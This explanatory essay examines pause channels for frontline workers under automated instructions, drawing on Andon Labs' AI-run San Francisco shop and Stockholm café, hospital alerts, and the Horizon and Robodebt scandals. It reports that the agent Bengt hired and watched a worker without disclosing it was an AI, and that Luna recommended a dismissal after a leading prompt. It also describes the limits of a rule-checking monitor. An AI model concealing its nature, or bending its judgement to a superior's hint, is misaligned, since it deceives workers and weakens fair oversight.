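# Frontline workers as sensors of system failure: pause channels and the treatment of staff in automated operations experiments

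## What is a pause channel, and in what sense is a worker a sensor?

In a growing number of workplaces, software chooses the next task and a person carries it out. A hospital program flags a patient and a nurse starts treatment; a scheduling system assigns stations in a restaurant and the crew work them. Workers are often the first to see that an instruction is wrong. Research on whether they can then stop the process, and on how working under such instructions affects them, draws on safety science, medicine, factory management and, lately, a few businesses run by AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision).

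A few years ago, Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Protocol called for rapid intravenous fluids, and the charge nurse told Hart to start them. But Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and he warned that so much fluid could fill her lungs. The charge nurse insisted because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid.

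The story comes from Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* and is Hart's own account; the hospital said it could not comment on a specific case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026), an entry in a public register of harms and near-harms involving AI, therefore qualifies almost every clause with "reportedly" or "purportedly". Nobody can say for certain that the fluids would have hurt her, but the case is still useful for defining terms.

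Hart is a frontline worker, meaning someone who carries out the physical or customer-facing steps of a process that other people or a machine direct. An automated instruction is a direction to such a worker that software generates or chooses without a person approving it first. The order Hart received falls just outside this definition because a charge nurse passed it on, though the reason she gave for insisting was the alert. The staff schedule at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that an AI agent manages, fits the definition better. In a post titled *On Running a Real Business*, the agent lists schedules among dozens of daily decisions, most of which "happen without human input".

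A worker acts as a sensor when an organisation uses her observations to detect that its system is failing. To prevent harm, those observations must reach someone who can act on them in time. A pause channel is a known, protected route by which a worker can halt a process immediately and bring someone with authority to look at it. It is known if she can find it when she needs it, and protected if she loses nothing by using it in good faith, even if she turns out to be mistaken. By his own account, Hart had no pause channel when he refused, though a doctor was within earshot.

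A halted process also needs a safe state, a condition in which it can wait without causing further harm. This is fairly simple to arrange in software. Temporal, a vendor of tools for coordinating long-running computer processes, describes a pause in which the system sends out no new tasks, lets those under way finish, and keeps its place. Physical processes are harder to pause, since even soup left on a counter can spoil. Toyota's andon, the cord or button a line worker uses to call for help, stops the line only if the trouble persists, and then only at a point where everyone is between steps, as Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* explains. Hart's patient had almost no safe state, because withholding the fluids left her with the low blood pressure she came in with. The value of the halt therefore depended on how quickly somebody found another treatment, which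 is why the definition includes a person with authority as well as a stop.

### Four things that resemble a pause channel

Suppose an AI agent manages a café's stock and menu. On Thursday morning it messages the staff to use up Monday's cooked chicken in the lunch sandwiches. According to the stock record, the chicken is good for another day. A worker opens the tub and the chicken smells sour. She thinks the fridge door was ajar overnight.

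The example is invented, but it resembles real events. The Associated Press' *The barista is human* (2026) reports that an AI agent oversees nearly everything except brewing and serving at a Stockholm café. The agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to the operating company's own account, quoted in Willison (2026). UNB's coverage of the same café quotes Emrah Karakaya of KTH Royal Institute of Technology, who gave a food safety problem as an example of a failure that would raise questions about responsibility.

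With a pause channel, the worker presses a hold button in the app that delivered the message. The agent then cannot send out any order with chicken in it, at her counter or any other. The tub goes on a marked shelf in a working fridge, which is the safe state, and a manager who has the power to throw the stock away calls her back within minutes. The pause can be narrow enough that the café keeps selling coffee.

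An override replaces one automated decision with a human one while the process goes on. The worker makes the next customer a cheese sandwich instead, but the agent still counts the chicken as stock, and the colleague who takes over at noon will get the same message. An override is better than a halt for an isolated mistake because it is quicker and less disruptive, but it is the wrong tool for a fault that will recur. Workers can't always count on being able to override a decision, either. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States about the AI systems they used daily. Two of them, both bank branch managers, described loan decisions that ignored the reasons for a bankruptcy, such as a natural disaster, and a system that gave them few ways to record the exception or change the result.

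A complaint or suggestion box carries information to somebody who will read it later. A note about the fridge door may well prevent next month's spoilage, but it won't keep spoiled food out of today's lunch. A channel can be a complaint box even if its name suggests that it stops work immediately. Mark Graban, who writes Lean Blog, describes a hospital "stop the line" mechanism for patient safety that led to an email inbox, or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail.

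An individual refusal withdraws only one worker's labor. If a worker refuses to serve the chicken, a colleague who is more worried about the rent may serve it. The phrase "refusal of dangerous work" also usually refers to danger to the worker, whereas here the customer is at risk. Hart's act was a refusal, and if the physician had been in another room, the charge nurse could have asked a different nurse.

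Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing to someone who can expose or punish it, often outside the organisation, such as a food inspector or a newspaper. It tends to take weeks or months. A sour tub and an out-of-date stock record are not wrongdoing, but it could become wrongdoing if the café ignores the hold button and sells the sandwiches. Workers may therefore become whistleblowers if nobody answers the pause channel.

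### Work as planned and work as done

In this example, the agent has the entire stock record, but the worker holding the tub is right about the chicken. Safety researchers describe the difference between their positions with the terms work-as-imagined and work-as-done. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) defines work-as-imagined as the assumptions, explicit or not, that people hold about how work should go, and work-as-done as what actually happens, in one case or routinely. Hollnagel traces the idea to French ergonomics and a 1955 book by Ombredane and Faverge. A plainer name for work-as-imagined is "work as planned".

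Hollnagel argues, roughly, that any plan for work rests on assumptions about the conditions in which it will be done. Makers of computer chips and drugs can keep conditions close to those assumptions, at considerable cost, but most industries cannot. A mismatch matters little when a person plans her own morning, because she is there to notice it quickly and change either the plan or the work. People who plan work for others do so earlier and elsewhere, so they can't correct it this way. They do their best with what Hollnagel calls "incomplete, delayed and partly obsolete information".

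Safety specialists distinguish the blunt end, where people plan and manage, from the sharp end, where people act. According to Hollnagel, the distinction caught on in the early 1990s as a way to show that performance at the sharp end also depended on earlier events and events elsewhere in the organisation. The worker's advantage therefore comes mostly from her position. She carries out the plan in actual conditions, where a wrong assumption shows up as a smell or a catheter before it appears in any record.

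Hollnagel was writing about human planners, but his argument seems to apply to software too, possibly more strongly. A café manager who doubts the stock list can go and check the fridge, while an agent has only what people type in or devices measure. In the example, nobody had typed in that the door was open.

Workers can still be wrong. The older tradition of scientific management assumed that the plan was correct and that practice fell short of it, but it would also be a mistake to assume the reverse. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams call the understanding of those who do the work "detailed and precise", but add that these people prioritize the task in front of them. The two concepts are meant for comparing plan and practice without deciding beforehand which is wrong. A supply chain analyst interviewed by Lee and colleagues complained that coworkers who ignored the system's output broke things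 for everyone else. He may have been right, since a worker who is the first to see a local mismatch may not see the whole process.

Better planning will narrow the gap between plan and practice but not close it. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory calls a complete understanding of work-as-done in health care an unattainable ideal, because the work keeps changing. Mismatches are therefore ordinary, and workers presumably fix most of them without comment, by swapping an ingredient or skipping a step that makes no sense that day. These fixes are useful, but each one also removes the evidence that the plan was wrong. Hollnagel wants organisations to treat this gap as a source of information, which requires someone to report it.

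### How far the sensor comparison goes

Part of the comparison is literal. The worker is a detector that may or may not pick up a signal (the smell, the catheter). She can err by stopping when nothing is wrong (a false stop) or by failing to stop when something is (a missed stop). Her detection rate is the share of real faults at which she stops, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound instructions at which she stops.

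When faults are rare, most of a worker's stops can be false even if both her rates are good. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 instructions a month, 10 of them bad, and a worker stops the process at 8 of the bad ones and at 2 per cent of the rest. She stops it about 28 times, and about 20 of those stops, or roughly 70 per cent, are false. A manager who looked only at the stops might think her a nuisance, even though she is a good detector.

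Automated alarms also produce false positives. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false positives, and that policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one. This is one nurse's estimate, and his employer says it tests its systems rigorously. But if a hospital accepts roughly that rate of false positives from its alarms, it would be odd to demand a much lower rate from its nurses.

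Workers also need to maintain their skills to be good sensors. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's point that designers of industrial automation bring in a machine because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is working. An unskilled monitor would not know what to look for. For example, a café worker who has never handled raw ingredients is less likely to notice spoiled ones.

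The comparison between workers and sensors begins to fail because a worker can notice a problem without signalling it, whereas a thermometer displays whatever temperature it registers. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) describes how Brooke Levitt, a nurse at a San Francisco hospital, had an order to give a 16-year-old boy 39 antibiotic pills, which seemed like a lot to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the screen confirmed 39. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the pills. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

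Levitt worked as a detector in that she noticed something was wrong. She didn't raise it because each step towards doing so had a small drawback and each doubt had a plausible answer. The barcode check seemed to confirm the order independently, but it only repeated the order she was doubting. ALiEM, a site for emergency physicians, notes that the order had also passed through a technician, a pharmacist and a dispensing robot before it reached her. That could have reassured the last person in the line. In *The Nurse*, a chapter of his book on computers in medicine, Robert Wachter, the physician who interviewed her, describes the case as automation bias, in which trust in the software grows until people discount their own eyes and ears. That seems right but incomplete, because it also mattered that the head nurse was busy. Levitt was ten months into the job, and she would have needed less courage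 to hold the dose if there had been a quick and ordinary way to do it.

A worker has interests that can discourage or encourage stopping, which may cost her a bonus or give her a rest. She may also fear how an objection will be received, with some grounds. Hart's objection came across as defiance, and Melissa Beebe, a nurse who questioned a new monitoring device at UC Davis Health, felt that managers saw her and her colleagues as resistant to technology. Unlike an instrument, a worker also answers for what happens. Lee and colleagues found bank staff explaining the software's refusals to customers, and a recruiting director for whom departing from the AI's recommendation "feels like the decision that needs defending". Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show how workers can come to need a reason to stop when they need none to obey.

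She also has rights to pay and safe conditions, which do not depend on how well she detects anything. She has her own view of what counts as harm, whereas an engineer decides what a sensor measures. In the same interviews, a crew member at a multinational chain wanted to know why the scheduling system always put one particular colleague at the bar, and whether speed was really the reason. No one had asked him to look for unfair schedules. Designers who treat staff purely as detectors would probably dismiss his question as irrelevant.

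Justifying pause channels therefore takes more than a detection rate. It also requires explaining why workers should be able to halt a process, how much doubt is enough to do so, and why so many who have the power don't use it. Unlike thermometers, workers also react to the instructions they receive, so it matters how contradictory instructions from one day to the next affect their attention, their error rate and their ability to catch the next fault. There is also the question of how staff are treated in the experiments that depend on them. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, the company behind both the San Francisco shop and the Stockholm café, told Fortune (2026) that its approach involves zero human "decision-makers". People still do the physical work in both places, and calling them "sensors" leaves open whether they are instruments that supply labour and data or observers of harm whose judgement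 can change what happens.

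## What happened to the staff of the AI-run shop and café in 2026?

Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded the startup Andon Labs in 2023. *Andon Labs*, a profile on the website of the investor Y Combinator, lists a team of eight and opens with the claim that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." A human in the loop is a person who checks or approves what a machine does. The company wants to build organisations that work safely without one, and it studies how to control AI agents by letting them run real businesses. But so far people, including some staff hired by the agents, have caught many of the agents' failures.

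Some of these difficulties had appeared in an earlier, much smaller hire. Andon Labs had an office agent called Bengt, which could use a computer, a phone and a camera but could not lift anything. When the company told it to get a gym assembled, Bengt found a worker on the internet, phoned him with instructions, watched him through the camera, paid him ten times the minimum wage and left a great review. It did not tell him that it was an AI or that it was watching. When the company called him afterwards, he had no complaints. He had already guessed that the caller was a machine because it "sounded like a bot". Andon Labs considered both omissions mistakes and said it would make sure Bengt disclosed these things next time.

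### The set-up of the shop and the café

Andon Market is a boutique at 2102 Union Street in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, run by Luna, an AI agent that uses Anthropic's Claude models. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access, a phone, email and security cameras, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) compares Luna's role to a chief executive's because Luna picks the goods and sets the prices. Luna also chose the staff. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), it held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each with its camera off, and rejected computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. When one applicant remarked that they couldn't see a face, Luna replied that it was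 an AI and had none.

The people the AI hired at the San Francisco store greet customers, restock the shelves and, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), make the place feel human. Fortune reports two full-time hires, while Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) reports three by the summer, at least one of them part-time. Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay. The company's launch post promised that nobody's livelihood would depend "on an AI's judgment alone", but limited that promise with the words "For now."

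Petersson has also said that the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. This safeguard works only if the company notices the decision, and the company decides what counts as unethical. Success, a business magazine, reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it had hired. With so few employees, a difference in experience might explain the gap, but it is an obvious thing for the company to examine.

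The staff's AI manager, Luna, kept its name and job while its underlying model changed several times. Andon Labs says Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended dismissing an employee, although Stan (2026) names Sonnet 4.6 in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. In another incident that July, Luna was running Claude Fable 5. A photograph published with KQED's December radio report, *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), shows the name Claude Fable 5.2 on the checkout screen.

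Sources disagree about when the shop opened. Pirate Wires and News Anyway give 1 April, but according to TIME's account, as relayed in The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), it opened in March with its full $100,000. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, a local television report from April, describes the shop as less than two weeks old, which fits the later date better. The shop may have received the money in March and opened to customers in April.

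Andon Café opened in Stockholm's Vasastan district on 18 April, according to Business Today (2026). Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. Mona sourced the coffee beans, set the menu prices, applied for food permits and hired the baristas, and it manages the accounts. The café's budget was much smaller, at a little over $21,000. By early May less than $5,000 of that remained, against sales of about $5,700, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Mona messages the baristas on Slack, a workplace chat service, and people can also speak to it by telephone handset. Fortune reports that the café passed a labour inspection, which suggests that its formal arrangements were in order. But much of the trouble arose day to day, and an inspector could easily have missed it.

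### Working for an agreeable manager

Luna granted all 26 leave requests and excused 27 late arrivals. LobsterBlog, a commentary newsletter, adds that seven of the leave requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and that the shop closed as a result. Some staff enjoyed the leniency. One told Pirate Wires, "It's the easiest job I've ever had," and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". Felix Carson, apparently the store lead whom Axios calls Felix Johnson, also found Luna lenient. But he told TIME that having an AI boss was "nauseating" and that he stayed because he needed work, according to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*.

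An agent that approves nearly everything will also approve things that hurt people. In one reported case, an agent approved a month of work without a rest day, and the arrangement stood until humans intervened. Staff also saw a salary posted publicly and were asked to pay for purchases with their personal cards. In Stockholm, Mona "often" messaged baristas outside their working hours, according to Associated Press reporting relayed by PC Gamer, and some of those messages came at night. A human manager would probably recognize these as impositions and might hesitate. The agents treated them as routine business, and staff had to work out for themselves that they could say no.

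Luna could be strict when something prompted it to be. Success reports that it updated the employee handbook after security footage showed an employee checking a phone during a slow hour. Yet it accepted the shop opening more than an hour late. Staff could not easily have inferred from these reactions what it cared about.

TIME attributed the shop's losses partly to this leniency, which may overstate how much money a stricter boss would have saved. The shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186 after five months, a drop of $38,814. The lease costs $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, so the rent alone would nearly equal the drop if Luna's budget covered it. Luna had predicted a profit within three months, which the founders told KTVU was unlikely. The checkout screen in KQED's photograph shows $26,247.21, which may be the balance by the end of the year.

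The café's purchasing became its best-known failing. When the staff told Mona that they had no stove to cook the 120 eggs, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. It also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for what the Associated Press called a tiny café. Bread caused more practical trouble. Mona sometimes ordered far too much and sometimes none, and when it ordered none, the café had no sandwiches to sell.

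The baristas responded with a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the strangest purchases. Willison quotes the company's own description of it, so Andon Labs clearly knew about the shelf and seems to have taken it in good humour. The shelf usefully displayed the kind of evidence that quiet fixes usually remove, but it had no effect on the next order. One worker fairly described the job as having to "boss the boss". Mona and Luna formally ran the business, while the staff supplied the judgement about ovens, bread and tomatoes without matching authority over the orders.

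### The dismissal

Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers*, first reported in TIME on 14 August that Luna had fired an employee. Andon Labs published its own account, "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire", the same day, and said that to its knowledge no AI boss had fired anyone before. TIME dates the firing to July, while KQED's summary gives August, when it became public.

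Andon Labs asked Luna whether the shop had basic rules for its employees. It had none, so Luna immediately wrote a full handbook. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that under the handbook's attendance rule, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a formal written warning, and further lateness could bring fewer hours or dismissal. Luna wrote the handbook six days before it hired the worker in question, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news digest.

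Then Luna lost track of the handbook. An agent of this kind can use only a limited amount of text at a time. The rest is kept in stored files, and the agent acts as though they did not exist unless something prompts it to search them.

The worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna excused the lateness each time. On one Sunday, working alone, the worker opened the shop 68 minutes late. On another day, when the worker promised to arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was "no problem at all", that there was no need to rush and that the shop would open whenever the worker got there. The worker clocked in at 11:08. According to TechFeed, Luna formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals and said nothing about the other 11. Luna already had the information, presumably from the clock-in times, but did not act on it, so better detection would not have helped much.

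Someone at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning, followed by a written warning and then dismissal if nothing improved. It said there was "no prior formal step on file" and that it did not think the case had reached the point of dismissal, but it offered to go further if the lab saw reason to.

The Andon Labs employee then told Luna that there had already been several offline conversations about the lateness and that something seemed to go wrong on every one of the worker's shifts. The employee asked Luna to consider whether "this is really the right fit". Petersson conceded to TIME that this was "a leading question" which signalled the outcome he wanted. Luna now recommended parting ways and advised that a human tell the worker in a conversation. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried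 it out.

Accounts disagree about how much warning the worker had. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describes months in which Luna gave escalating warnings and extra training, and Dagens PS's *Kom för sent till jobbet*, a Swedish report that cites Business Insider, says much the same. But in the logs that Mint quotes, Luna could find no formal step. The offline conversations may explain the difference. If people had spoken to the worker and Luna had no record of it, both the reporters and Luna could have been truthful.

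On that reading, the worker received contradictory messages. Luna, the manager in daily charge, said not to hurry, other people said that the lateness was a problem, and a handbook that Luna had lost track of called for a warning after the third late arrival. This is an inconsistent procedure, meaning one that requires different actions in the same situation at different times or contradicts another current instruction. A conscientious worker might have discounted Luna's reassurances, but a worker could understandably have taken them at face value, since Luna's job was to decide such things.

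The dismissal may still have been fair. The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, which would exhaust most employers. A colleague told Pirate Wires that the worker was unreliable, and TechFeed reports that the worker bought personal snacks on the company card and ignored instructions. Petersson thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner, and Carson agreed. The worker remains unnamed, and the public story comes mainly from the company's logs and from colleagues, so the worker's side is missing.

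It is less clear who made the decision. Andon Labs announced that Luna had "decided to part ways" with the employee, but The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) also quotes the company admitting that "we had to remind her to act". Business 2 Community's *AI-Informed Dismissal* calls the process human-steered, which seems more accurate. The human review was probably a weak safeguard, because the company reviewing the recommendation had already indicated the answer it wanted.

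The company also replayed the scenario with seven leading AI models and concluded that most of them would have done the same. If the replay included the leading question, the result may mostly show that current models act on hints from a superior. That would suggest that the greatest risk to staff under an AI manager comes from whoever prompts it. Petersson worries about training instead. He told Business Insider that the experiment had not shown the AI to be more ruthless than a human, but he told TIME that developers are increasingly training models to be so.

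Luna was still lenient after the dismissal. In the other July incident, which News Anyway places after the firing, an employee announced a half-hour delay, went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna wrote "no stress, get here safe" and logged the matter as "no issue". It was running Claude Fable 5 by then, so the leniency had continued after a change of model.

### How failures reached a person

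The lateness became a pressing issue because somebody at the lab was paying attention. Andon Labs also runs a separate program that continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its system prompt, the company's standing instructions, and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule. People at the lab can then intervene through Slack.

This check monitors the agent and can catch only breaches of written rules. It might well stop Luna from doing something the prompt forbids, but excusing a late employee or ordering far too many candles probably breaks no rule. Accounts of the dismissal say that a person raised the lateness, and they do not mention an alert. The check may have a low false-alarm rate and still miss most of what went wrong in the shop, because so much of it was bad judgement within the rules.

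Researchers at the lab also read the Slack messages between the agents and the staff. This can catch failures that no rule anticipated, since anybody who reads an exchange about eggs exploding in an oven will understand the problem. But it only works if the worker has written something and a researcher reads it at the right time. If a barista works around a bad instruction without mentioning it in Slack, researchers won't see the problem there.

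Staff have also telephoned the company's engineers. This comes closest to a pause channel because a worker can start it herself and it reaches somebody who can change what the agent does. It falls short mainly because the agent goes on ordering, scheduling and messaging until an engineer picks up, understands the problem and acts. That may often take only minutes in a company of eight people who are closely interested in their own experiment, but the speed would then depend on the engineers' enthusiasm and the time of day, and it would be hard to preserve in a chain of fifty shops.

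The protection is also incomplete. Guaranteed pay removes one reason to keep quiet and is an advantage over many retail jobs. But the guarantees Andon Labs has publicised concern wages and legal rights. A worker might still wonder what happens to someone who calls an engineer three times in a week about problems that turn out to be nothing, since the engineers work for the company that reviews dismissals.

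Staff can most easily raise a problem with the agent itself. A corded telephone beside the checkout connects to Luna, and both agents answer messages. Staff do not seem to have been afraid to speak up. The baristas contradicted Mona about the eggs, apparently without the friction that Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse, faced when he contradicted a charge nurse. Many people stay silent for fear of annoying a superior, so this is a point in favour of AI managers, or at least agreeable ones.

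An agent's agreement may not last. Luna lost track of a handbook it had written itself, so a worker has little reason to expect it to remember her objection next month. The objection also may not reach anyone with authority over the agent. If she reports a bad order to Luna and Luna agrees with her, the report goes no further unless a researcher happens to read the conversation.

### What staff could halt themselves

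Staff could refuse an instruction, as the baristas did when they would not cook eggs in the oven. They could also override a decision in the kitchen by leaving the canned tomatoes out of the sandwiches, but neither step stopped the purchasing. The published accounts describe no control that let a barista hold Mona's next order or a shop assistant freeze a schedule that gave someone no day off.

In one exchange in Luna's logs, an employee left a solo shift without permission. The employee, whose dismissal the lab had already approved and Luna later carried out, messaged that they were going out and would be back soon. Luna answered "STOP, please do not leave", told them to turn around if they had already gone, and promised to handle whatever the problem was remotely once they were back on the floor. The front-door camera then showed the shop empty, with the door open and the sign lit. Luna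 recorded "a significant performance issue" that supported the dismissal.

Luna had good reason to object, because an open, unattended shop is exposed to theft and leaves any customer inside without help. The worker apparently gave no reason that would justify leaving. But Luna issued its order before it knew the reason, and a worker who felt faint or smelled gas might have sent just as short a message. The shop also has an obvious safe state, locked with no customers inside, but Luna did not suggest it in the messages that Mint quotes. A worker alone in the shop would need to know beforehand that she may close it this way, since she might not have time to argue with the manager.

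The shop did stop at least once, for a different reason. Two visitors came in while Luna was offline, and the staff could not serve them. Customers check out through the tablet on the counter, where KQED's photograph shows an invitation to call Luna and pay for the items, so a fault in the agent can prevent sales even when an employee is present. The two visitors lost little, but customers of a pharmacy built the same way could lose much more. The staff also appear to have had no way to take Luna offline themselves when it was making mistakes.

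## What do frontline workers notice that automated monitoring misses?

An automated monitor, like the café agent with its stock record, has only the data it receives. A till record shows how much cash should be in the drawer, but someone has to count the notes to find out whether it is there. Cameras and sensors supply more data, but someone has to decide beforehand where to put them, while a person in the room also notices things that nobody planned to measure.

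The worker also knows what is normal there. Somebody could have told Mona in advance that the café had no stove, but there are thousands of such facts about a kitchen, and it is hard to guess which will matter until an instruction conflicts with one.

Workers are also often present when a customer is harmed. A nurse at the bedside can see a patient struggling for breath before anyone has charted it, and a barista hears immediately from a customer who can't get a sandwich because Mona ordered no bread. A monitor that relies on complaints or sales figures detects such failures hours or weeks later, if at all.

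### Why a weaker detector can add more than a stronger one

Workers can also be useful as sensors even if they are worse than software at detecting faults, as long as they make different mistakes.

Suppose an automated check on a café agent's orders misses 10 per cent of the bad ones. The company adds a second, equally accurate check that reads the same stock record, so both approve the order when the record is wrong. In the worst case, they miss exactly the same orders, and 10 per cent still get through. Now suppose the company replaces the second check with a worker who misses 40 per cent of bad orders. If her misses are independent of the software's, 4 per cent (0.10 × 0.40) get past both.

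The share of faults that escapes both the software and the worker is the software's miss rate multiplied by the worker's miss rate on the faults the software missed. Her overall miss rate is only a rough guide to the second figure, because some faults are hard for anybody to spot and she may well do worse on the software's misses than she does on average. But if the software misses 10 per cent of bad orders and she misses 70 per cent of those, only 7 per cent get through, which is still better than a duplicate check.

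The argument weakens when workers get their information from the system they are checking, as Brooke Levitt did from her barcode scan. People who expect software to be right may also stop looking. Workers with the same training can miss the same problems, so ten of them are not ten independent checks. If either the software or the worker can halt an order, the café also has to deal with mistaken halts from both.

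These are reasons to expect workers to catch certain faults, and two public scandals, one British and one Australian, offer some evidence that they do. The scandals can't show how often workers succeed, though. Both are famous partly because the people who complained turned out to be right, and complaints from staff who wrongly blame the software seldom lead to a public inquiry.

### Horizon

Around September 1999, the Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its British branches. Subpostmasters, who run most of these branches under contract, used it to record transactions and balance their books. Bugs sometimes made it show losses or gains that did not exist. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry, found in the first volume of its report that postmasters began complaining of false data almost as soon as Horizon was installed.

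Post Office branch managers noticed that the accounts did not match what they knew of their own branches. Kamran Ashraf, who ran a branch in Hampstead Heath with his wife, had one shortfall of £2,429.90 that grew to £3,482.13 without explanation. Damian Owen, who managed a branch near Bangor in north Wales, says that its account balanced when a new version of Horizon arrived in 2010, and that an audit no more than a few weeks later found about £25,000 missing. The Post Office did not challenge this personal testimony at the inquiry, and the chair made no findings of fact on it. But the general finding that Horizon produced illusory shortfalls does not depend on any one person's testimony.

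Postmasters reported the problem mainly to a telephone helpdesk, and some also told regional managers. Jacqueline McDonald's branch in Oxfordshire made 256 calls about transactions and balancing just before the audit that led to her suspension. She says she got no meaningful help. The Post Office asked her for more than £93,000, and in 2011 a court sentenced her to 18 months in prison. Another postmaster, Christopher Trousdale, expected auditors to find a shortfall and was "hopeful that they would be able to correct the system errors". They found £7,846.34 missing, and the Post Office suspended him the same day.

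An audit that compares the cash counted with the software's own figure is a poor check on the software. The Post Office used its Horizon software to monitor postmasters and relied on the data as proof of theft, fraud or false accounting. Until 2013, the Post Office brought the prosecutions itself in England and Wales. A postmaster who reported that Horizon was wrong was therefore drawing attention to a shortfall for which the Post Office might prosecute him.

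According to the Horizon inquiry, a large number of postmasters complained that the helpdesk made them feel they were the only ones with balancing problems. The family of Martin Griffiths, a postmaster in Ellesmere Port, say this happened to him. This matters for detecting faults as well as for treating staff decently. A postmaster whose books don't balance can't tell from his own branch whether the cause is a bug, theft by an assistant or his own mistake, and the inquiry accepts that some shortfalls were errors by branch staff. The Post Office could reasonably have doubted any single complaint. A few hundred similar complaints from unconnected branches would have been much harder to dismiss, but the callers had no way to count them.

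The records also obscured much of the evidence. Many postmasters made up the shortfalls with their own money, and Griffiths's parents contributed about £62,000 in savings. Once someone had paid, the books balanced and the records appeared to show a settled debt. Guilty pleas probably had a similar effect. The inquiry's chair has little doubt that lawyers advised many of the accused to admit false accounting, because a theft conviction would probably have meant immediate prison. Anyone who later counted convictions would have found what looked like steady confirmation that Horizon's figures were right.

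Before Horizon was rolled out, some employees of Fujitsu, its supplier, had discovered that it could produce false losses and gains. Postmasters could say which branch had the wrong balance and on what day. Combined with what those employees knew, these details would have been a good basis for an investigation. Instead, the inquiry found, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", although a number of its employees knew, or should have known, otherwise. Computer Weekly's *Top 10 Post Office scandal stories of 2025* (2025) notes that the inquiry had yet to publish a more substantial report.

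In 2009 postmasters formed their own group, the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, which finally compared their cases. About 555 claimants took the Post Office to court, and in 2019 a judge accepted their main arguments. By then, on the inquiry's estimate, courts across the United Kingdom had convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. About 10,000 people are eligible for redress, and the inquiry's chair could not rule out that 13 deaths by suicide were connected with the affair. The Ministry of Justice has quashed 611 convictions under a 2024 Act, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026).

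### Robodebt

In the Australian case, the software worked as intended but applied a faulty rule. The Department of Human Services compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with tax office records to find people who had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave income over longer periods, so the scheme averaged it across fortnights.

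Suppose a student earns $26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the second half. She correctly reports no earnings while on the benefit. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over 26 fortnights and assigns $1,000 to each, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 every fortnight that she was claiming. The tax record and the division are both correct, but the method wrongly assumes that she earned the money evenly. A second program that checked the sum against the same tax record would approve the debt. A person who looked at her payslips or listened to her on the phone would learn that she earned all the money before she claimed the benefit.

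Public servants raised concerns, some of them very early. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, expressed reservations in 2014 about the proposal going forward without testing. A pilot still began in April 2015, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023. The department did not stop using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019.

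Collins foresaw a problem at the planning stage, which is different from a frontline worker seeing a false debt on her screen. Macdonald also points to unnamed public servants, quoted throughout the Commission's report, who felt silenced when they voiced concerns. Some of them left the public service. Their testimony is better evidence of how the department received warnings than of how accurately staff could identify false debts. But silencing staff also keeps a department from finding out how accurate they are.

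Some information was also distorted on its way up. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) concluded that two of the six people referred to it over the scheme had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that one of them, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled officers of another department in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, wrote of "dishonesty and collusion to prevent the scheme's lack of legal foundation coming to light" (InDaily, *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report*, 2023). A worker's warning would have had to get past people who had reasons to stop it.

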